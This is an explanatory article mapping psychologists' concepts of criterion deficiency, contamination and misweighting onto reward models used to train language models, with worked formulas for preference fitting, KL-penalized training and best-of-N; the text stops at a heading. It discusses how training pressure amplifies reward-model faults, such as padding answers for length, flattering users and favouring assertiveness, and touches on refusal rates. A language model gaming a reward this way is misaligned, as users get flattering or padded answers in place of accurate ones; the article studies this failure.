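# Criterion deficiency and contamination in reward models

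## What are deficiency and contamination, and what is a reward model?

Criterion deficiency and criterion contamination are terms from industrial-organizational psychology, the study of people at work. A measure of performance is deficient if it leaves out part of what matters, and contaminated if it is affected by things that do not matter. Psychologists developed the distinction in the mid-twentieth century while trying to establish whether hiring tests identified good workers.

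A reward model is a much newer kind of measure. It is a machine-learning model that scores the responses of a language model, the sort of system behind ChatGPT or Claude. Developers treat the score as a stand-in for how good a response is, and train the language model toward responses that score high. A reward model can therefore be both deficient and contaminated, and some familiar failings of language models, such as padded answers and flattery, may be examples of one or the other. It is harder to say whether sorting them this way helps predict which failings training will make worse, and answering that requires explaining both sets of terms first.

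### One salesperson

Suppose a company judges a salesperson by yearly revenue. A good salesperson closes sales, but also describes the product honestly, keeps customers for years, hands leads to colleagues and files orders that the warehouse can read. Psychologists call all of this, including the parts that nobody could measure, the *ultimate criterion* ("criterion" here means a standard of success). The ultimate criterion is the target, and revenue is the *actual criterion*, the proxy that the company uses because it can't measure the target.

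The target and the proxy overlap because closing sales is part of the job and shows up in revenue. This overlap is the proxy's *relevance*. *Deficiency* is the part of the target that the proxy misses, such as describing the product honestly. *Contamination* is whatever affects the proxy but isn't part of the target, such as the wealth of the sales district, since someone who inherits a rich district will sell more without selling better. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, recounts that critics faulted sales volume for both problems, as a partial measure of performance and one contaminated by working conditions outside the worker's control.

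More factors are involved when a job's output is harder to count. In the textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion*, Brown uses the example of an administrative assistant and draws two overlapping circles, one for the target and one for the employer's measure. Typing speed, punctuality and dealings with clients lie in the overlap. The measure leaves out filing efficiency, creativity, and written and oral communication, which are part of the target. It also includes the supervisor's liking for the assistant and the assistant's attractiveness, which are not.

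Brown also gives relevance a number: the share of the target's variance (how much it differs from worker to worker) that the proxy accounts for. A little algebra shows how each fault lowers it. Suppose that three things vary independently across salespeople: the part of performance that revenue captures, with variance R; the part that revenue leaves out, with variance D; and the irrelevant part of revenue, with variance C. Then

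relevance = R / (R + D) × R / (R + C)

Deficiency shrinks the left-hand fraction and contamination shrinks the right-hand one. With R = 6, D = 4 and C = 2, relevance is 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. If D = 2 and C = 4 instead, relevance is 0.75 × 0.60, which is also 0.45. Even if a company could learn this figure, it would not know whether to add something to its measure or take something out. Gottfredson likewise notes that two measures can be equally biased overall and yet have different contaminants and deficiencies.

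### Where the terms come from

The usual citation for the ultimate criterion is Robert Thorndike's 1949 book *Personnel Selection*, which defines it as "the complete final goal of a particular type of selection or training" (quoted in the National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures*, 1991). Thorndike had set out the idea two years earlier in *Problems and Techniques* (1947), a report on the tests that the US Army Air Forces used to pick aircrew during the Second World War. The final goal for a bombardier might be to drop every bomb in combat on its target with maximum precision. But the bombardier also had to fire a gun, and a gunner had to help the crew identify targets as well as shoot at them, so a complete ultimate criterion would usually have many parts.

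The ultimate criterion was also unavailable, because psychologists got to the combat theatres only late in the war and the records there were incomplete and awkward to use. They mostly judged their tests against earlier results, such as whether a cadet finished primary flight training. Thorndike concluded that the complete ultimate criterion is never available in practice, so people must judge a proxy's relevance largely by reasoning about the job.

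He also saw that irrelevant variation in a proxy could make a worthless selection procedure look successful. In his example, a vocabulary test might predict grades in gunnery school well but be useless for finding good combat gunners.

Thorndike distinguished contamination from unreliability. If a gunner's score varies by chance, the variation weakens every relationship between the score and anything else, but it cannot create a stable false one, and a larger sample compensates for it. Later writers define contamination differently. Brown includes random measurement error alongside systematic bias. The narrower sense, which leaves out random error, fits the definition better because random variation in a score is not a response to anything.

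Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias*, complained that psychologists insisted on validating their tests but gave little systematic thought to building the criteria. Deficiency and contamination are the textbook pair of faults, but *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching module from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), lists four biases, adapted from Brogden and Taylor. The other two are "criterion distortion" (improper weighting of the elements) and "criterion scale unit bias" (inequality in the units of the scale).

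The two forgotten items, distortion and scale-unit bias, are also worth keeping. Distortion, or *misweighting*, means that the proxy contains the right parts but weights them wrongly, as when a company counts a one-off sale as heavily as winning a customer who will come back for ten years. Scale-unit bias means that equal steps on the measure do not represent equal steps in performance. For example, going from $100,000 to $200,000 in sales may take far more improvement than going from $900,000 to $1 million.

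Changing the weights on the parts of a criterion can change how well a test appears to predict it, even if no part is added or removed. The National Research Council describes how the Marine Corps scored infantry riflemen on hands-on tasks. A core of basic duties made up 60 percent of the total, live fire with the rifle 25 percent, and more advanced versions of two core tasks 15 percent. An aptitude score that the Corps used to assign recruits correlated .51 with land navigation, one of the most heavily weighted core duties, but only .13 with live fire. Shifting weight from live fire to land navigation would therefore make the aptitude test look better at predicting who makes a good rifleman.

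Samuel Messick gave the two faults their most general form, in educational testing. He described them in a 1989 chapter that Shepard, in *Evaluating Test Validity*, calls a landmark, and again six years later in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. In this literature, a "construct" is the quality that a test should measure. *Construct underrepresentation*, which is deficiency, means that the assessment is too narrow and leaves out important dimensions of the construct. *Construct-irrelevant variance*, which is contamination, means that the assessment is too broad and its scores include reliable variation from something other than the construct. Messick holds that every assessment has both faults.

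Messick also distinguishes irrelevant variance that lowers scores from irrelevant variance that raises them. Heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge make the test harder for poor readers and lower their scores for reasons unrelated to their knowledge of the subject. An unintended clue in the wording of a question makes it easier for those who notice and raises their scores.

He warns that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is a contaminant if the construct is mathematical knowledge, but a proper part of the score if the construct is the broader "mathematical power" that the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics had adopted as a standard. So people must say what the target is before they can call a trait a contaminant, and those who disagree about the target will disagree about which traits are contaminants.

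### How psychologists look for contamination

Unequal opportunity, as with the rich sales district, was an early worry. Bingham and Freyd (1926), in *Procedures in Employment Psychology*, thought output was the best criterion, provided that it depended mainly on the worker's own ability and persistence, which it often does not. A literature review from the early 1950s, which the Army Research Institute later released, lists complaints about other criteria: accidents often have causes beyond the individual's control, promotion and length of service depend on business conditions, and employers rarely give raises for merit.

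Another standard case is the rater who knows the test results. Bingham and Freyd warned that such a rater "is apt to have in mind success in these tests" when judging the worker. SIOP gives a modern example, in which a supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a critical-reasoning test and then rates the employee's decisions on the job. The test will seem to predict performance because knowing the score influenced the supervisor's rating. Ratings also reflect how much raters like a subordinate and whether the two share an ethnic background.

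The form of a measure can also contaminate it. The National Research Council points out that military training grades rest largely on written tests, so they may depend on verbal ability more than the job does. Contamination can also arise when groups face different standards. Thorndike describes primary flight schools that differed in how readily they failed their cadets. If strong and weak candidates were spread randomly over the schools, this difference added only a little random error to the results. But if one school used a new training method and another used the old one, nobody could separate the effect of the method from that of the standard.

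In all these cases, an investigator identifies a suspected contaminant, measures it, and checks whether the criterion varies with it. The company with the salespeople can look up household income in each district and see how closely revenue follows it. It can then compare salespeople within the same district or statistically adjust revenue for income. It can also keep test scores from supervisors. Gottfredson describes validation in general as testing hypotheses about what a score means, and recommends keeping a careful record of how a measure was developed as a good source of possible contaminants to check.

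A correlation with a suspected contaminant does not prove contamination, though. If the company sends its best people to its richest districts, revenue will rise with income partly because those people are better at their jobs, and correcting for income will remove some of the effect of merit along with the effect of luck.

### Why deficiency is harder to find

Psychologists look for deficiency mainly through job analysis. They list the tasks that make up a job, ask people who know the work how critical and how frequent each task is, and compare the list with what the criterion covers. Gottfredson doubts that such lists are complete. Analysts who break a job into separate tasks can miss work that belongs to no single task, such as handling several tasks at once, setting priorities or coping with a colleague's mistakes. They also tend to drop rare tasks, sometimes before asking how critical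 they are. The more a job consists of unpredictable situations that call for judgement, the worse the list represents it, and Gottfredson expects lists to leave out the most in intellectually demanding work.

Comparing a measure with a second one can also hint at deficiency or contamination. Brown cites a 1995 meta-analysis by Bommer and colleagues, who found a corrected correlation of only .389 between objective measures of performance, such as output, and subjective ones, such as supervisors' ratings. The two kinds of measure evidently pick up different things. But the correlation alone does not show whether output leaves out teamwork, ratings contain favouritism, or both, and to what extent.

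Poor job analysis is only part of the difficulty. An investigator who suspects a contaminant can measure it and look for its effect on the score, but a missing part of the target leaves no trace there. Finding it requires comparing the score with the target, which nobody can observe. Brown adds that deficiency includes aspects of performance that nobody thought of when building the measure, and those will be missing from the checklist as well as the score.

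Attempts to measure both faults have made little progress. Hodge's (2010) master's thesis, *Issues in Validity Generalization: The Criterion Problem*, tried a method for evaluating contamination and deficiency on 378 employees of an international financial institution, using one rating of current performance and another of future potential. The combined criterion predicted no better than a single one. One thesis is weak evidence, but the method's failure is consistent with the logic.

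### What the criteria were for

Most of these criteria served only to evaluate tests. A psychologist gave a test to a group of people, later measured how well they did the job, and calculated how closely the test scores matched job performance. The National Research Council illustrates this with an invented group of 400 people. Of the 100 with low test scores, 47 perform unacceptably, while of the 100 with high scores, only 2 do. The employer would then hire by the test and no longer need the criterion.

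Psychologists and their clients often chose a criterion because it was convenient. The National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991) reports that they mostly used training grades or supervisors' ratings as a surrogate for job performance. It quotes the psychologist Rains Wallace's complaint that they concentrated on "criteria that are predictable rather than appropriate".

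Many faults in a criterion are harmless in this use. Gottfredson, citing Brogden and Taylor, explains that a bias in the criterion doesn't affect the choice of tests as long as it is uncorrelated with the tests under study. If district wealth is uncorrelated with scores on an arithmetic test, contaminated revenue figures will still lead to the right choice of test. The leaked test score is so damaging because it is correlated with the test by construction.

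Supervisors and employees who did not care about a rating collected for research care a good deal about one that decides promotion or pay, and they may start "gaming" it, a word Gottfredson borrows from another author. She cites a finding by Bartlett that scores on the same performance measure, taken once for research and once for appraisal, are sometimes uncorrelated. Evidence that a measure was valid in research does not by itself show that it is valid for appraisal. A reward model is more like an appraisal, because developers build it in order to raise the scores it gives.

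### How developers make a reward model

A language model generates text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training on large amounts of text makes it fluent, but a fluent answer is not always helpful or truthful. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can say with some reliability which of two answers they prefer, and developers train the reward model on these choices.

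Developers start with a large set of prompts. A language model writes two or more responses to each prompt, and a rater, either a person or another AI model, picks the best one. The developers then take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with a part that outputs a single number. This number is the *reward* for a given prompt and response.

To connect the numbers with the raters' choices, developers commonly use a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has reward r(A) and response B has reward r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

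P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 percent probability of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73 percent probability, and one that leads by two points has an 88 percent probability. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to every response doesn't change them. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

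Training adjusts the model until it assigns high probability to the choices that raters made. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores two points below. In the second case, training adjusts the model's parameters to narrow the gap. Over many thousands of pairs, the model learns to score responses that no rater has seen.

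The formula measures reward in units of rater agreement, so a slight advantage that everybody notices can outweigh a grave error that many people miss. Suppose 95 of 100 raters prefer the tidier of two answers, while in another pair only 60 of 100 spot a factual error and choose the correct answer. A model that fits these choices exactly will score the tidier answer 2.94 points above the less tidy one, and the correct answer 0.41 points above the incorrect one. This is an instance of Brogden and Taylor's scale-unit problem, and it can cause misweighting even when every rater is honest.

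A reward can also come from a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria that a developer writes for a response. A *verifier*, which is another model, judges whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is some total of those judgements. Wherever the reward comes from, developers usually test the scoring on a fixed set of responses, called the *audit distribution*. For instance, they may count how often the response that people preferred gets the higher score. The responses that the language model writes after training on the reward may look quite different from those in the audit distribution.

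### How developers use it

The language model in training is called the *policy*, and the same model before this training is the *base policy*. In each round the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. Left to run freely, this can carry the policy into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and train the policy to maximize

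average reward − β × KL(policy, base policy)

KL stands for *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the trained policy's responses have moved from the base policy's. For each response that the trained policy writes, we divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the base policy and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over many responses. If training has changed nothing, it is zero. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes movement away from the base policy.

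The best possible solution to this trade-off is a policy that gives each response its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If one response scores one point higher than another, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Real training only approximates this solution, but its results still depend on β. A point of reward has the same effect in the formula whether it comes from accuracy or from something irrelevant.

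A simpler method, *best-of-N*, leaves the policy unchanged. The base policy generates N responses to the same prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. With N = 16, the kept response has an 81 percent chance (1 − 0.9^16) of ranking in the top tenth of the base policy's output by reward. The KL divergence of the kept responses from the base policy is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. This bound is 0.64 for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16, so the output moves away from the base policy slowly as N increases.

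A lower β, longer training and a larger N all push responses harder toward a high reward. This push is commonly called *optimization pressure*. *Amplification* is the growth of a fault under this pressure, so that an irrelevant trait becomes more common in the responses or the responses get worse on a part of the target that the reward model doesn't measure.

No published work appears to apply the psychologists' terms "deficiency" and "contamination" systematically to reward models, so the matches below between the two fields are not established usage.

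| Term | For the salesperson | For a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Target (ultimate criterion) | Everything that good selling consists of | Everything that makes a response good |
| Proxy (actual criterion) | Yearly revenue | The reward |
| Relevance | Closing sales raises revenue | Better responses get a higher reward |
| Deficiency | Revenue leaves out honesty toward customers | The reward leaves out errors that raters could not detect |
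| Contamination | A rich district raises revenue | A trait that makes the response no better raises the reward |
| Misweighting (criterion distortion) | Repeat custom counts for too little | Tidiness counts for too much against accuracy |
| Optimization pressure | Bonuses and promotions that depend on revenue | KL-penalized training or best-of-N |

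## How does the distinction carry over to a reward model?

A response has many features: it can be more or less accurate, clear, long, polite and so on. Some of these features belong to the target and some don't. Suppose that the target is a weighted sum of the valued features, f₁ to fₙ:

target = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

The reward has its own weights for the same features, and it may also respond to irrelevant features, s₁ to sₘ, and to chance:

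reward = v₁f₁ + … + vₙfₙ + c₁s₁ + … + cₘsₘ + noise

*Deficiency* means that a valued feature has zero weight in the reward (w is nonzero but v is zero). *Contamination* means that an irrelevant feature has a nonzero weight c. *Misweighting* means that the v's are nonzero but out of proportion to the w's. The noise is random error, which is not contamination in the narrower sense.

An invented reward can have all three faults at once:

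| Feature | Weight in target | Weight in reward | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 1 | Misweighting (too low relative to clarity) |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | Misweighting (too high relative to accuracy) |
| Admitting uncertainty | 1 | 0 | Deficiency |
| Length | 0 | 0.5 | Contamination |

Suppose response A is one unit more accurate than response B, B is two units longer, and they are otherwise equal. A scores 3 points higher on the target. On the reward, A gains 1 point for its extra accuracy and B gains 1 point for its extra length, so they tie.

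Deficiency and misweighting have no sharp boundary between them, since a weight of 0.01 on accuracy is hardly better than none. In the most extreme misweighting, the weight has the wrong sign, as when raters mark an answer down for admitting doubt.

Doubling every weight in the reward leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, but it still affects training. With a KL penalty, it has the same effect as halving β, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

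Some researchers write rewards as a weighted sum of features from the start. In the mushroom-foraging task in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, for example, the features are a mushroom's colour, shape and weight. A real reward model is a neural network, and nobody can directly read off how much weight it gives each feature. Lamparth and colleagues describe how to estimate these weights by choosing a list of features, measuring them on every response in the audit distribution, and finding the weighted sum that comes closest to the rewards. The estimates depend on the responses as well as the model. If a model rewards extra length up to 300 words and gives no reward for length beyond that, its estimated weight on length will be large when the responses are all under 300 words and near zero when they are all over.

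### Where the faults come in

Faults can enter through the choice of what to ask raters, through the raters' judgements, and through the model fitted to them.

Raters can only express a preference between the responses they see. If the two answers in every pair are equally honest, the raters' choices can't show how much they value honesty. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) calls the features that differ within pairs a dataset's "measurable" preferences, and the features that predict raters' choices its "expressed" preferences.

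Raters for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 language models, and the responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment used a single model, prompted to write four answers with diverse values, and those answers differed more in content, such as whether they discussed environmental issues. PRISM's raters therefore had less opportunity to show what they thought of environmental advice.

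The choice of pairs can also introduce contamination, even if every rater judges perfectly. Suppose a developer gets the better answer in each pair from a stronger model, which happens to use more bullet points. Raters choose that answer because it is correct, but a reward model can fit their choices by rewarding bullet points. How the developer puts the question to raters also matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, lists instructions, interface design, expertise, culture and fatigue among the things that change raters' judgements.

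Raters also introduce errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that people's overall preference scores reflect many kinds of error but under-represent factuality and inconsistency. This is deficiency if raters miss false statements altogether, and misweighting if they notice them but penalise them too little. The study also varied how assertive the outputs were. It found that assertiveness distorted people's judgements of errors and that people preferred the more assertive outputs. Like the supervisor who has seen an employee's test score, these raters let an impression of one thing affect their judgement of another.

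Finally, the fitted model can depart from the raters' choices because some leanings of the language model it started from can survive training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Compared with the Gemma-based models, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher and words about relationships, such as "love", lower.

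The ten models had different training histories, so the researchers also trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models on the same data with the same settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed, and then levelled off about a third of the way through. Larger datasets shrank the final gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. The researchers also added models based on a third family, Qwen, and 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between these and the other two.

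The raters can't have caused this difference, because both models learned from the same choices. But reward models usually score much longer answers, and the experiment doesn't show which model, if either, has the right weights.

Faults at different points can also interact. If no pair in the data differs in honesty, raters' choices don't constrain the weight for honesty. The fitted model may then keep whatever leaning it inherited from the language model instead of setting this weight to zero. A gap in the comparisons shown to raters could therefore produce an arbitrary weight in the reward. Christian and colleagues found that more preference data weakens the inherited leanings, which is consistent with this effect, though they did not test it directly.

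### Which target?

Every diagnosis in the table of weights depends on the target column. Gehrmann (2025) points out in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that what a reward model should measure, including when a language model should refuse a request, depends on the application and the policies governing it. A refusal that suits a homework helper for children may be a failure in a tool for security researchers, so the reward model for one may be contaminated when judged by the standards of the other.

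People who work on the same application can also disagree about whether the target is what raters prefer or what is true and useful. Suppose raters prefer assertive answers, but assertiveness makes an answer neither truer nor more useful. If the target is what raters prefer, a reward model should favour assertiveness, and one that ignores it is deficient. If the target is what is true and useful, a reward model should ignore assertiveness, and one that favours it is contaminated.

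The usual test of a reward model counts how often it agrees with human raters' choices. This treats their choices as correct, so a model that reproduces all their mistakes will get a perfect score.

Refusals show how much can depend on the choice of target. Movva and colleagues found that in data from LMArena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, after adjusting for length. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset, complying with violent or illegal requests instead lowered an answer's chance by 14 points. Relabelling the LMArena examples in which users had voted against refusals improved safety on a benchmark by 37% without reducing overall performance. The original votes may have recorded the users' preferences quite accurately, and the relabelling replaced those preferences with a different target.

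In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) seem to avoid this choice by defining an artifact as anything in a response that is independent of the intention behind the prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response, and favour responses for which it succeeds. The decoder preferred an original response to a version rewritten in a different style in up to 87.7% of cases, but it did no better than chance at picking responses that people had chosen over ones they had rejected.

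Staying on topic is different from being good. A false answer can address the question directly, and correct grammar is valuable whatever the question is. Lu and colleagues found that safe refusals of harmful requests could look off-topic, so they switch off their correction when it conflicts too strongly with the raters' judgements. This exception means the method again depends on a judgement about what a good response is.

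### Whether raters have a preference to measure

Taking raters' preferences as the target assumes that raters have preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they often don't, citing sixty years of research on surveys and judgement. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway.

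Other people form a judgement on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind, so they may choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" than when they read about a "10% mortality rate". Still others have firm views but interpret the question differently, so that "helpful" means informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how common instability is by finding cases where the same person had rated very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are. One PRISM rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to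 a reworded version of it. Most ratings were steadier than these examples. For PluriHarms prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

A rater who answers at random adds only noise to the feature weights. If a rater's answers depend on the wording of the prompt or the order of the options, they add contamination. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "supportive" supplies weights for supportiveness rather than helpfulness.

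The best reply to the argument is that statisticians already know how to handle unreliable raters, and Ghafouri and colleagues discuss it themselves. Statisticians can model how erratic each rater is and how ambiguous each item is, and try to recover the underlying preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that having no opinion and having an opinion that is swayed by wording call for different remedies. They add that inconsistent raters also score prompts differently. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

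The 13-point gap may partly reflect how people use the scale, since somebody who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 will be both severe and consistent. A statistical model can also include a term for each rater's leniency, but the reply fails on this point because the model can't recover an opinion that the rater never had.

It is uncertain how much this matters for reward models. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another, and they leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. Their argument is most convincing for contested questions of value. If the target on those questions is what raters prefer, it may have no settled weights to compare a reward against. If the target is what is true and useful, raters serve to measure it, and their instability is measurement error.

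### How a missing feature creates a contaminant

Deficiency can produce contamination even when the target is clear and the raters are perfectly consistent. Suppose the target is accuracy plus useful detail, A + D, but the reward model's only inputs are accuracy and length, L. All three features have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Detail has a correlation of 0.6 with length, and accuracy is independent of both.

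If the model gives accuracy a weight of a and length a weight of b, its average squared error is

E[(A + D − aA − bL)²] = (1 − a)² + 1 − 1.2b + b²

This is smallest when a = 1 and b = 0.6, so the best reward the model can learn is A + 0.6L. Length has no weight in the target but a weight of 0.6 in the reward, because it stands in for the missing detail. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. A model trained on pairwise choices would show the same pattern, though not exactly the same numbers.

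On ordinary responses, the contaminant, length, helps the reward predict the target. Accuracy alone accounts for 50% of the variance in the target, while A + 0.6L accounts for 68%, so removing length from the reward would lower its relevance. But length helps only while it correlates with detail. Padding a response by two standard deviations, without adding any detail, raises the reward by 1.2 points and leaves the target unchanged.

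If the model could also observe detail, the best weights would be 1 for accuracy, 1 for detail and 0 for length, so repairing the deficiency would remove the contamination. A partial repair would remove some of it. If the model observed detail with random error as large as the variation in detail, the weight on length would fall from 0.6 to about 0.37.

### Which features are spurious?

Machine-learning researchers often call an irrelevant feature "spurious", but not always in the same sense. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, call a feature spurious if its correlation with the true reward (the target) is negligible. In the example above, length has a correlation of 0.42 with the target, so it is not spurious by this definition.

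Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the average value of the target does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are fixed. Length is spurious because longer responses are no better than shorter ones with the same accuracy and detail. This conditional definition is closer to the idea of contamination, because it separates a feature's own contribution to the target from its correlation with other features.

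However, the conditional definition depends on which features are listed. If the list contains only accuracy and length, length is no longer spurious, because among equally accurate responses the longer ones have more detail on average.

It also requires features that can vary separately. Lamparth and colleagues give the example that a response's length limits how many exclamation marks it can contain. If the other features completely determined a feature, it could not vary once they were fixed, and it would automatically count as spurious.

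The length of real answers is harder to classify than length in the example. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that length contributes directly to quality, by making an answer more comprehensive, but is also linked to hedging and sycophancy. Their definition can't divide a feature into good and bad parts, so it will generally classify length as a whole as relevant.

Preference data alone can't show which features are spurious, partly because two features may always vary together in the data. If the longer response in every pair is also more detailed by the same amount, then A + D, A + L and A + ½D + ½L all assign the same probability to every choice. More pairs of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

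Even if length and detail can be separated in the data, the choices show only that raters favour longer answers. Raters may enjoy reading them, or may take length as a sign of detail without checking. The choices could be identical in both cases, but only the first would make length part of a target based on what raters value. Movva and colleagues likewise warn that the features they found are correlated with raters' choices and may not have caused them.

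Further evidence has to come from outside the choices. An experimenter can rewrite a response to change its length while preserving its detail, or get a trusted source to judge its quality. Researchers can also ask people about features directly. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, people compare individual features of mushrooms as well as whole mushrooms. Someone who explains a choice by colour and shape may reveal that weight doesn't matter to them.

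### What a fixed rubric can miss

With a rubric, the developer writes the features down instead of inferring them from choices. The verifier may still misjudge whether a response meets a criterion, but that is a different fault from leaving a criterion out. Gupta and colleagues prove that, in one sense, every fixed rubric leaves something out. For any finite list of criteria, there is some possible target that has no correlation with any weighted sum of them. The best prediction of that target from the criteria is no better than always guessing its average.

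In the proof, each way of scoring responses is a direction in space, and uncorrelated scores are at right angles. A list of n criteria spans at most n dimensions, but the space of possible scores has more than n, so at least one direction is at right angles to all the criteria. A target in that direction is uncorrelated with all of them.

For a small example, suppose that a rubric has two criteria, correctness and confidence, and that the target is for a response to be confident when it is correct and hesitant when it is wrong. Four kinds of response are equally common:

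| Response | Correctness | Confidence | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Confident and wrong | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Hesitant and correct | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Hesitant and wrong | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Multiplying either criterion by the target, row by row, and summing the products gives zero, so no weighting of the two criteria can track the target, even though together they contain all the information needed to calculate it. The developer could add a third criterion for whether confidence matches correctness, but by the theorem, the longer list would miss some other target.

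This implies little about realistic targets. In the proof, the target is chosen after the rubric so that the two are uncorrelated. A real user who wants confidence to match correctness also wants correct answers, and the rubric would measure that part of the target. Gupta and colleagues say that their theorems are meant to give insight into how fixed criteria fail, and do not refute those criteria's performance in complex real-world settings.

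The theorem also gives no reason to prefer Gupta and colleagues' own method, in which a language model writes new criteria for each prompt. The total score from that method is also a function of the prompt and the response, so it counts as a list with one criterion, and some possible target is uncorrelated with it. Support for writing new criteria has to come from experiments, such as the 2.1% improvement they report on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

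Some evidence also suggests that short lists predict raters' choices fairly well. Movva and colleagues automatically extracted 32 features from each of seven preference datasets, such as whether a response uses emojis. About four of the features applied to a typical pair of responses. They then predicted raters' choices from a weighted sum of these features. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the sums averaged 0.672 and full reward models averaged 0.766. They calculated that the features achieved 67% of the reward models' improvement over guessing. But the researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, so the result doesn't show how well a short list would capture accuracy.

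## What should optimization do to each kind of fault?

A reward with the wrong weights may still improve a policy, or it may make the policy worse, depending on how each feature changes as training moves the policy toward higher rewards. For the ideal result of KL-penalized training, a short formula gives these changes. They depend on which features tend to occur together as well as on the features' weights in the reward.

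### How pressure changes a trait

As before, the ideal policy reweights the base policy's responses by e^(reward/β). Let r be the reward and let b stand for 1/β, so that a larger b means more pressure. Let g be any trait that we can express as a number, such as a response's length, or a 1 for responses that flatter the user and a 0 for the rest. To get the average of g after training, we average over the base policy's responses and give each one a weight of e^(br):

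average of g after training = E[g e^(br)] / E[e^(br)]

E means the average over the base policy's responses to one prompt. Subtracting the old average, E[g], gives the change:

change in g = (E[g e^(br)] − E[g] E[e^(br)]) / E[e^(br)] = Cov(g, e^(br)) / E[e^(br)]

The last step uses the definition of covariance, which is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Since the denominator is always positive, the trait increases exactly when it has a positive covariance with e^(br). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). They use it to study how training makes models more likely to endorse users' mistaken beliefs, but it applies to any bounded trait.

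When b is small, e^(br) is close to 1 + br, and the formula reduces to

change in g ≈ b × Cov(g, r)

If this covariance is positive on average over the prompts, weak enough pressure increases the trait. For a yes-or-no trait, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward between responses with and without the trait, where p is the share of the base policy's responses that have it. Suppose 20% of responses flatter the user and score 0.5 points higher on average than the rest. With b = 0.5, flattery rises by about 0.5 × 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.04, from 20% to 24%. If the base policy almost never flatters, p(1 − p) is close to zero and weak pressure barely changes how often it does.

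Best-of-N has its own version. Suppose a response scores at least as high as a fraction U of the base policy's responses. It beats N − 1 rivals with probability U^(N−1), and it can come up in any of the N draws, so best-of-N multiplies its probability by N × U^(N−1), if we ignore ties. With N = 2, for instance, the highest-scoring response becomes twice as likely and the median response stays as likely as before. The multiplier averages one, so by the same steps

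change in g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Now take the earlier weighted-sum reward, with valued features f and irrelevant features s. Its covariance with the trait is a weighted sum too:

Cov(g, r) = v₁Cov(g, f₁) + … + vₙCov(g, fₙ) + c₁Cov(g, s₁) + … + cₘCov(g, sₘ)

The target's weights don't appear in this formula, so being valuable does not by itself affect how a feature moves. If the trait is a contaminant, say s₁, one of the terms is c₁ times the variance of s₁, which pushes the contaminant in the direction of its weight. If the trait is a valued feature that the reward leaves out, its own term is zero, so only its covariances with the features in the reward can move it.

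### A worked example

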